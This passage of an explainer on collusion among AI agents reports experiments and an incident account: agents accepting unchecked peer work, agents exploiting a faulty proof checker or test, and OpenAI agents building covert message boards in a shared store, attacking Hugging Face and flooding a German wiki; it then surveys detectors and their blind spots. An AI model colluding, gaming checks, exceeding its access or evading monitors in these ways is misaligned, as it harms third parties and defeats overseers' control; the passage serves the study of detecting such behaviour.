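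Replacing one of the agents was less effective. With the reward off, the remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer always refused. With the reward on and a newcomer from a different model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new. Drexler's advice to mix different models gave little protection here, because the reward pushed every model toward collusion.

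Cahyono's results probably overstate how persistent the behaviour is, since he resumed only pairs that had already colluded within ten episodes. They also come from one game, in which the agents kept a full record of past events. Wiping the whole record always stopped the collusion, but removing only the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts usually didn't.

### Training can push either way

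Training agents on the same points would reinforce the collusion, and adding a fine for accepting faulty work is an unreliable fix. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further *λ*. Luo and colleagues show that accepting without evidence still pays whenever

*λ* < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*)

The fine has to exceed 36 when *p* = 0.95, but only about 11 when *p* = 0.87. As agents get better at their tasks, a larger fine is needed to keep them checking one another.

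Luo and colleagues instead rewarded each verdict according to the evidence behind it. With the complete log, a correct verdict scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. Without the log, rejecting scored 0 and accepting scored −1, even if the work turned out to be right. They trained Qwen3.6-27B this way on 192 interactions of six episodes each, and also rewarded it for solving its own tasks. The agents still saw the original points and feedback during play.

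On task sequences held out of training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% before training to 1% after, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (87.0% before and 86.5% after). The trained model still accepted 92.3% of the time when it received a complete log, about as often as before, so it hadn't simply learned to reject. When paired with an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

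This suggests that developers can change models' willingness to collude, at least for a rule they have specified. The method requires a program that can reliably check whether the evidence arrived, and in this game a simple text comparison was enough. Few real reviews have such a clear standard. Luo and colleagues tested different wordings and message limits, but not a different kind of collusion.

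Training can also produce collusion that nobody asked for. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2024) reported that optimisation pressure alone could produce hidden signalling between language models. Nakamura and colleagues describe the method as training sender-receiver pairs on a single channel. The finding now matters mainly as an early demonstration that Motwani and colleagues' inequality could hold in practice.

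### Agents that refuse

In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, GPT-5 largely refused an incentive to pass off bad code as good, while the other six models accepted it.

Agents can be much more likely to break a rule after seeing another agent get away with it. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave coding agents tasks with a defective automated test, told them not to exploit the defect, and let them report it instead. His 17 experiments covered six models and 20,111 submissions. In one experiment, 94% of agents that had seen another agent's shortcut accepted broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

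The 4% control result suggests that most of these agents wouldn't have broken the rule without an example to follow, even though exploiting the defect would have benefited them. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a colleague's accepted shortcut in 84 trials and noticed every time that the test was faulty, Newsroom America reports, while others gave in much more readily. Rejection helped less than one might hope, since 59 of 172 agents still broke the rule after a reviewing AI had turned down nearly all the shortcuts.

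Vaid planted the first violation in most of his experiments. In groups of 256 agents, rule-breaking then rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, and warnings from rule-following agents limited its spread. The agents were copying a shortcut that worked, which required no agreement among them.

*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, were set to prove 71 mathematical statements. The researchers did not plant a violation. The agents could use a public message board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for complaints. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the researchers told the agents to produce genuine proofs and warned them that the system would reject attempts to get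 around the checker.

The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and others learned of it from the library. Nine agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, and five more refused at first but later gave in. Another 24 declined to use it, and the remaining 62 never noticed it.

Agents gained by cheating because each problem went permanently to whichever agent submitted a solution first. Those that stayed honest had fewer and fewer problems left to solve. Some of the agents that gave in had also stopped believing the warning. After its peers cheated without consequence, one reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", The Next Web reported in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

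Even so, 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw (63%) refused to use it. Only some of the 24 tried to report anything, according to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), though press accounts often label them all whistleblowers and contrast them with the 14 that cheated. Some agents that used the flaw also reported it, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research.

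The split gives some support to Drexler's side of the argument about independence. All the agents were copies of one model with the same general task, yet they didn't all make the same choice once their experiences differed. However, at least one objector suspected that its alignment was being tested, which may have made it behave better than it otherwise would. The cheating also spread in full view of the group, so the experiment can't show how many agents would report a scheme that only its members could see.

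The objectors' complaints had no effect on the result because nobody was reading them while the experiment ran. One agent filed formal reports and stopped working in protest, but others still used fake proofs to claim all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Drexler argues that a single refusal can expose a scheme, but 24 refusals didn't stop this one, because no one was there to act on them.

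## What happened when agents meant to be isolated found one another?

Google DeepMind's researchers gave the agents in their experiment a message board. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI intended to work alone began building their own. By July about 1,200 of them were using one, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of AI agents taking offensive action without authorisation.

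The company published that report on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### The store that joined them

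OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let many of the sandboxes fetch it from one internal package store instead of the internet. These agents shared a login, and the store didn't separate one user's activity from another's, so one agent could leave something there and another could find it.

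On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. The shared login let them do this without breaking into anything.

People at OpenAI came across the agents' activity several times before they grasped what it was.

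| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board | The board stayed in use |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents that were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders looking into an outage found that agents had taken control of the store | OpenAI took the store offline and replaced it |
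| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the new board and to signs of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and shut down the board |

The volume of the agents' activity caused the July outage. The replacement store started empty, so the messages were lost. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

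Training probably helped the agents rebuild so fast. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, partly during the weeks when the first board was up. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels, even when the agents had no tool for collaborating. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply. Replacing the store removed the old messages but did not change what the model had learned.

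### Five days in July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't provide a way in. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The agents broke the rules mostly on tasks they couldn't complete by following them, as in the experiment where complete logs never fitted into a message.

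Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on a shared message board. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

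The agents soon found a way to get the expected answers without doing what the tasks asked. But they believed that a scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could apparently have submitted the answers and passed.

The attack grew out of this unnecessary project. Some agents thought that data held at Hugging Face might show how the scorer worked. After one of them found a way in on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped their own work to help, and by that afternoon about 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack. Agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

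OpenAI's report emphasises agents looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn about the scorer. The Wijk team had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons each. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The team didn't have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

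### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of its name removed, referred to PHASEONE10841 as its predecessor and continued that agent's work.

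PHASEONE[big] then became a manager. During its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that started with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%, but even 17% is a large share for one agent to reach in a group of 1,200.

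The agents also developed rules for sharing things. They named owners, asked others to hold off, and vetoed one another's plans. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it. Other agents applied the rules less carefully. One proposed a riskier step, gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

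Nobody had designed these conventions, and some appeared more than once. An agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but no one wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time it spread. Agents could also understand messages too terse for an outsider to follow easily. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the readers and writers were the same or similar models with similar tasks. These agents could explain what they meant, whereas the hidden conventions that Dineen and colleagues studied took many rounds of feedback to establish.

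### Giving up one's own task

Agents in the group ran some experiments that could benefit only other agents, because whoever ran one would finish, or probably fail, its own task. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left, and some recruiters applied pressure. One told a reluctant agent to "please honor commit". An agent with a very large remaining budget worried about wasting it, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after its peers persuaded it.

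To some extent, the agents adopted one another's goals. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no agents that took from the board while leaving others to do the work. But many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting, because the risk to its result seemed too high. Of the 100 agents whose reasons for joining the attack the model sorted, only 21 mentioned helping the group and 25 mentioned an assignment. Most of them also believed they stood to gain from what the attack might reveal.

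### Agents that declined

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many of them recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One gave its reasoning as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to do anything that could damage Hugging Face's servers, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board if it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A peer vetoed the email, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the agent complied. So the group's rules could restrain its members as well as draw them in, at least on a minor point.

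No agent tried to tell a human. The investigators found between three and six that considered it. One said there was no user to notify, and another said reporting wasn't its task.

This bears on Drexler's hope that one defector can expose a scheme. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would have been 0.09%. The agents were therefore either much less inclined to report than that or not deciding independently, and probably both. About 95% of them ran on the same model, and they were reading one another's justifications.

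They also lacked an obvious place to report to. The DeepMind agents had a complaints channel, and most of those that knew about the flaw refused to exploit it. The two cases differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in behavior to the channel alone, but providing one takes little effort.

The 90% figure can't be generalized to all of OpenAI's agents, because most of the tens of thousands the company had launched never appeared on the board. Those that did were more likely to have hard tasks and a large allowance for reasoning, which gave them a reason and the time to go looking.

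### Had they become one agent?

The case shows all three signs that limits have failed for a group. The agents pooled information that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also pursued an aim no one had assigned, and in doing so harmed both their operator and a third party. "Collusion" therefore fits here much better than it did for the agents stuck with a rule they couldn't follow.

The effort also outlasted its members. PHASEONE10841's successor continued its project. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain control of the store.

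Still, the group was a clumsy sort of agent. Its members duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and sometimes posted under the wrong name, so some began signing their messages. The group also depended on particular members. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, apparently because something outside the group ended their runs. All the main coordinators of the attack were gone by then or soon after, and activity dropped sharply before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

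Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, but they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way past the scorer they imagined, but they had done serious damage to another company. A group's poor organisation therefore shouldn't reassure an operator much.

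### A board that anyone could have read

One agent called the board "a covert mailbox". It was a covert channel in the sense that OpenAI had built the store to carry software, not conversation. The agents wrote there in compressed but recognisable English, without using steganography, and no monitor routinely checked it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says, more exactly, that they used "unauthorized channels".

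The isolation failed because the people in charge had overlooked storage that the agents shared. A defence against hidden codes would not have helped, because the messages never passed through a checkpoint where anyone could have altered or blocked them.

Noticing the board wasn't enough either. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but the company is judging its own system in hindsight, and its staff didn't stop the evaluation after an alert on 27 June, even though they correctly worked out that agents were using the store to communicate.

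OpenAI also points out that these agents lacked the safeguards it gives to customers' agents. In early tests after the incident, the tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than a hundredth of its former level when the company used the instructions and software from its coding product. If that holds up, the rates in this case are little evidence of how agents behave in ordinary deployments, and better evidence of how they behave in training and testing, where developers often switch safeguards off.

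### What the investigators could and couldn't check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they saw dates from 7 July or later. The account of the first board in May therefore relies on what OpenAI told them. So does the account of how its staff responded, since the investigators had agreed not to assess that. They also couldn't question the main model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and its own researchers couldn't use it either.

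Within those limits, their evidence was good. They had records from about 1,300 agents, including private reasoning. To test how complete the collection was, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the senders, and identified 99. This was possible only by the third visit. Until then, their records covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack, and they rewrote much of their report when the rest arrived.

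No one could read all the records in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes and tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators say they can't rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they accept that they may have missed subtler ones.

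The inquiry's independence is open to dispute. Its title includes the word "independent". OpenAI (2026) called it a "third-party assessment" in a July update on the incident, but also referred to an independent review in its technical report. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, and they changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to its comments. They state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report.

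The investigators say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their findings. Those findings are strongest on what the agents wrote and did between 8 and 13 July, where the investigators could check the records themselves. No outside inquiry of this kind has examined whether OpenAI should have acted sooner, and the company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

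### The German wiki

Agents had also been leaving messages for one another in public. In late August, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched for signs of this and found DseWiki, an old German wiki for programmers. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, the wiki had received only about ten edits in 20 years before automated accounts arrived on 11 May. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits in May and June.

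By mid-June, agents facing timed web-search questions were using the wiki to share information so that others wouldn't have to start from nothing. Scoring one of these agents would therefore have meant partly scoring the others' work. The wiki's administrator took the pages for spam and deleted about 100 a day, but the agents created about 400 a day, so the site gained roughly 1,500 pages in five days. The administrator had spotted the activity in June without any way of knowing what it was, although Stanciuc writes that it went undetected until late August.

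The edits are public, but the link to OpenAI is an inference. Around half of the usernames seemed to refer to the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site afterwards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters report. Each clue is weak by itself. An account can have any username, many companies rent Microsoft's servers, and the employees may have visited only because OpenAI was looking into the matter. Together the clues make the link likely, though Gulf News notes that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

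OpenAI disputes several other claims. Reuters reported that company officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it, and quoted a researcher at King's College London who called the activity a hacking attempt. OpenAI rejected that description, citing its own analysis. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and that the wiki was connected to the Hugging Face breach, but it did not deny in these replies that the agents were its own.

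The wiki and the breach may well be separate incidents with a common origin. The first note in OpenAI's package store appeared one day after the activity on the wiki began. Several people at OpenAI also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Before the researchers published, OpenAI said it couldn't respond properly to findings it hadn't seen. Afterwards, it told TechCrunch it was reviewing them.

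## How can covert coordination be detected?

An overseer who can read the services' messages may still fail to recognise coordination. The administrator of the German wiki could read everything the agents left there but took it for spam. Some forms of coordination leave no recognisable sign in the messages. An overseer may also be able to observe what the services do as a group, how a service reacts to a message, or a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). The table compares these with the three forms of collusion that Denamganaï distinguishes.

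| What the overseer sees | Open agreement | Private convention | Shared incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Yes, given enough of the conversation | Only if the convention leaves traces | No |
| Joint actions | If the outcome changes | If the outcome changes | If the outcome changes |
| The receiver's reaction | No | Yes, if the signal is in the wording | No |
| Activations | In tests with instructed colluders | In tests with instructed colluders | Weakly at best, so far |

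### Reading the messages

Detecting open agreement depends heavily on how much of the conversation the monitor reads. In Denamganaï's simulated markets, one monitor saw only one seller's messages and missed all the collusion. A second monitor, also running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, saw every seller's messages and reported collusion in 44 of the 50 markets. That total included nine of the ten markets where no sellers had a private agreement. In the other markets, the second monitor never named the two sellers who had one.

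The nine alarms may not all have been mistakes, although they were counted as errors. The sellers in those markets talked openly about price floors, and the monitor may have been right to flag that talk. In the auction experiments described earlier, sellers who could chat sometimes coordinated without being told to. Still, a monitor that raises an alarm in nearly every market can't help an operator find the colluding pair.

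Agents' messages sometimes contain little evidence of covert coordination. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, only one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 discussions, the experimenters secretly told some members to steer the vote towards the unsupported option. In 57% of these discussions, none of those members argued for that option in public before the vote.

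To estimate how much a reader could learn from the public arguments, Mohsin and Rahman gave a classifier every member's position in every round. It caught 5% of the attempts with false alarms allowed in 1% of the comparison discussions. This result limits only monitors that see just the positions, though Mohsin and Rahman treat it as a ceiling for monitors that read text. A language model that read the discussions caught 25%, so tone or phrasing must provide some evidence.

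By Mohsin and Rahman's figures, all the colluders voted for their option in roughly 14% of the silent attempts, compared with about 78% of the others. A monitor that reads messages therefore misses fewer of the completed schemes than the 57% suggests. If the colluders use a perfectly secure convention, though, the monitor cannot detect the collusion better than chance.

### Comparing what the agents do

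Collusion is harmless if it never changes what anyone does, so an overseer can ignore the messages and look at the results. The regret measure in *Colosseum* uses this approach, as does comparing prices with a benchmark. In the test of GPT-5.2 sellers described earlier, the average price was 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Comparing prices this way would reveal high prices that come from shared incentives, which the messages don't show. Outside a simulation, however, nobody knows the competitive price exactly.

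When there is no benchmark, an overseer can check whether one agent's behaviour predicts what happens to another. Mutual information measures this:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

Suppose one supplier describes its bids in one of two ways, equally often, and a rival wins half of all rounds. If the description is unrelated to whether the rival wins, the mutual information between the two is zero. If the rival wins 90% of rounds after one description and 10% after the other, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits per round, out of a possible 1.

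Short records show some mutual information by chance. An investigator can allow for this by shuffling the records many times and comparing the real value with the shuffled ones. If the shuffled values average 0.05 bits with a standard deviation of 0.08, a real value of 0.53 is six standard deviations above that average.

Shuffling tests rule out chance as the explanation for a dependence between agents, but they don't rule out innocent causes. Two suppliers that both respond to a rise in steel prices will behave alike, and two copies of one model may do so without ever communicating. An overseer who finds a dependence still has to find its cause.

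### When the agents have different owners

An operator can inspect the services it runs itself, but in a marketplace where each bidding agent belongs to a different company, nobody can inspect every model or read every private instruction. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this case that uses only what an outsider can observe.

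The August 2026 design combines mutual information and shuffling with signs of unusual wording, timing and tool use. The operator runs the detector on episodes known to be honest and sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of them trigger an alarm. Ghanem also wants to test the detector against colluders who change their methods in response to it, since a detector that can recognize only one convention may miss another.

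Ghanem derives a limit on any such detector. Let *ε* be the relative entropy between the records that honest and colluding agents produce, this time with natural logarithms. Then

sensitivity ≤ false-alarm rate + √(*ε*/2)

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. If *ε* is 0.005 for one round and the operator accepts 1% false alarms, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases from that round. A longer record helps. Over 100 independent rounds, *ε* adds up to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. If the overseer sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, the limit falls to 26%.

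For this reason, Ghanem suggests keeping summaries of each agent's behaviour between sessions, so that weak evidence can accumulate. A real detector may still fall far short of the limit. The paper labels every number in its result tables an illustrative placeholder awaiting measurement, so it has a design and some theory but so far no evidence that the detector works.

### Replaying a message to an outsider

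An overseer who can rerun a service has a more direct way to look for a private convention. If a message carries a signal in its wording, rewording it should change what the intended partner does, while an agent that doesn't know the convention should carry on much as before. Denamganaï built a test on this idea, called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening, and applied it to logged conversations:

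1. Take a prompt that the partner received, including the message under suspicion.
2. Have a paraphraser reword the message and keep its meaning.
3. Replay the original and the reworded versions to the partner, several times each.
4. Do the same with an outsider. This is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
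5. Measure how far each one's actions changed, and subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

The measure of change is total variation distance. If *p*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* with the original wording and *q*(*a*) its probability with the new wording, then

TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

It runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 1, when the two sets of actions don't overlap at all.

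Suppose the partner keeps its price 90% of the time and lowers it 10% of the time after the original message, and the rewording changes this to 40% and 60%. The partner's distance is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The outsider goes from 60% and 40% to 50% and 50%, a distance of ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The outsider's distance is subtracted because an innocent reader may also respond a little differently to new wording.

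Chance can also produce a distance. With five replies to each version, a service that ignores the message might keep its price three times in one batch and twice in the other, which gives a distance of 0.2. To correct for this, Denamganaï replayed the unchanged message in two separate batches and subtracted the distance between them.

He tried the test in five market conditions, with ten markets and 40 replayed hours in each. Every agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. One condition had no collusion. In the other four, two sellers shared a reward for their combined profit, and some pairs also had a code, a plainly stated intention, or both. The last two rows of the table separate the hours in which the stated intention agreed with the code from those in which it didn't.

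| Market condition | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared reward, stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Shared reward, code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code and stated intention, in agreement | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code and stated intention, in conflict | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

The test flagged every condition with a code and no others. In an earlier run with the code alone, rewording moved the partner by 0.615 and had no measurable effect on the outsider, so the score came entirely from the partner. The two message monitors failed to separate the same conditions. The one that read every seller's messages flagged six of ten markets with the code alone and nine of ten with no collusion.

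These results come from a single-author October 2026 preprint that tested one model in one kind of market. Denamganaï supplied the code, and a script wrote the speaker's messages. The experiment therefore shows that the test can detect a partner following a known code, but it doesn't show how well the test would detect a convention that two services developed themselves.

The test can't find signals in a message's meaning, because rewording doesn't remove them. It can also miss a convention that comes from training, because the outsider has the same trained parameters and may react just as the partner does. It changes only the latest message, so a signal in earlier ones would survive. It also doesn't find collusion through shared incentives or in plain language. It would probably have found little on OpenAI's message board, where agents wrote in recognisable English.

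A high score doesn't prove harm either, because services that work together for months may develop harmless shorthand that an outsider can't follow. It does show that one service acts on something in the wording that an outsider doesn't, and that service's records are a good place to look for the reason.

### What could a reader decode?

Usman Anwar and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2026, the steganographic gap. As Denamganaï describes it, an auditor picks a question and compares how much a message helps two readers to answer it. The receiver knows how the message was encoded, and the sentinel doesn't:

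gap = usable information for the receiver − usable information for the sentinel

Suppose the auditor asks which of four connections is malicious. If an update gives the receiver 1.5 bits of usable information and the sentinel 0.2 bits, the gap is 1.3 bits. An ordinary report that names the malicious connection gives both the same amount, so its gap is zero.

Dineen and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison when they tested the same receiver with and without its interaction history.

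The gap can expose a signal before any partner acts on it, which the replay test can't do. But a positive gap is weak evidence of collusion if nobody ever uses the information in the message. The auditor also has to ask about the information that is hidden. If the message hides a price and the auditor asks about a delivery date, the gap will be close to zero. Denamganaï reports that Anwar and colleagues tested the measure only where a model communicated with itself, so its value for separate services is still unclear.

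### Looking inside the models

An agent's activations might reveal a plan that it never states in its messages. Rose, Cullen and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) using probes, small classifiers that read activations. They trained each probe on examples from colluding and honest agents. Training finds the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups, and a new agent's score is how far its activations point in that direction.

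NARCBench is a set of simulated tasks for testing detectors of covert coordination. Its basic tier has 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. Four agents discuss a choice and vote, and in half the runs two of them have privately agreed beforehand to push the worse option. The second tier uses unfamiliar settings, such as sabotaged code review, stock manipulation and slanted news. In the third, one blackjack player hides information about the cards in table talk to help a partner bet.

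The monitor has to combine several agents' scores without knowing which agents collude. One of the five methods takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If four agents score 3, 2, 0 and −1, the first method gives 3 and the second also gives 3, from 2.5 − (−0.5). If the second agent had scored 0, the first method would still give 3, but the second would give 2 because only one agent would stand out.

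Two more methods feed the scores or the activations into another classifier, and the last measures how similar the agents' activations are. As they expected from their theory, Rose and colleagues found that no method was best in every case. Taking the maximum works well when one agent shows a strong sign, while averaging works better when several show weak signs.

Detection performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The tests covered four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B and a version of gpt-oss. All four reached 1.00 on committee scenarios from fields left out of training. On the blackjack task, which was not in the probes' training data, the best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples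 from the committee tier, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

The other unfamiliar settings were harder. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. That false-alarm rate is itself uncertain, because this tier has only 36 honest runs and the blackjack task has 20. A detector that raised no false alarms in 20 honest runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 14%. An operator would also have to choose a method without knowing which would work best.

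### Instruction or decision?

Every colluder in NARCBench was instructed to collude, and no honest agent was. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by reusing the 50 committee scenarios and adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it.

Researchers used NARCBench's method to train a probe on their own data from Qwen3-14B agents. It couldn't distinguish agents that colluded from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). A second probe, trained with refusers among its honest examples, caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction to collude and the private messages from the agents' input and rescored the same public messages. The refusers' prompts had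 also contained a note that they had declined, so the probe had apparently relied more on the prompt than on the agents' decisions.

Timing can also make a detector look better than it is. NARCBench scores its committee runs after the vote, when the result may already reveal the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman found that flagging any committee in which someone voted for the worse option gave an AUROC of 0.99. That rule detects nothing before the vote, when an operator could still act.

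To look for the decision itself, researchers gave agents identical prompts and let them choose whether to collude, so the prompts couldn't explain any difference between the 1,802 agents that joined and the 560 that refused. A probe trained on clear cases of joining and refusing distinguished the two in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. In the main experiment, it still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the decision, but the best version of this probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

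Probes that mostly detect instructions are still useful when an operator can't find the problem by reading a service's prompt. An outsider may have slipped an instruction into the service's input, or training may have given the service an aim that no prompt mentions. Mohsin and Rahman tested the second case by training a collusive goal into some agents' parameters. Their stronger probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC about 0.99). At its original threshold, it flagged every group that contained them, but also 21% to 28% of the honest groups, so an operator would have to reset the threshold.

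The evidence is weaker for collusion that nobody instructed. Rose and colleagues applied their probes to the game with the impossible review rule, in which agents accept work they can't check. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than chance on published records of that game, while a count of the words in the messages reached 0.89.

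Rose and colleagues found explicit talk of collusion in only 2 of 229 rounds. Their result may differ from that last one because they looked in the agents' reflections and the reasons given for their verdicts, while the other team's classifier read the messages between agents. The original study of the game found that models also differ in how openly they agree to break the rule. An operator probably has to check both the messages and the agents' reflections and reasons, as well as activations if it can. It can't read the activations of a closed model that it reaches only through a developer's service.

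### How often is an alarm right?

Collusion may be rare, and then even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 pair of services in 1,000 colludes, and a detector catches 95% of colluding pairs but also flags 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 pairs it will raise, on average, 0.95 correct alarms and 999 × 0.05 = 49.95 false ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95) ≈ 1.9%

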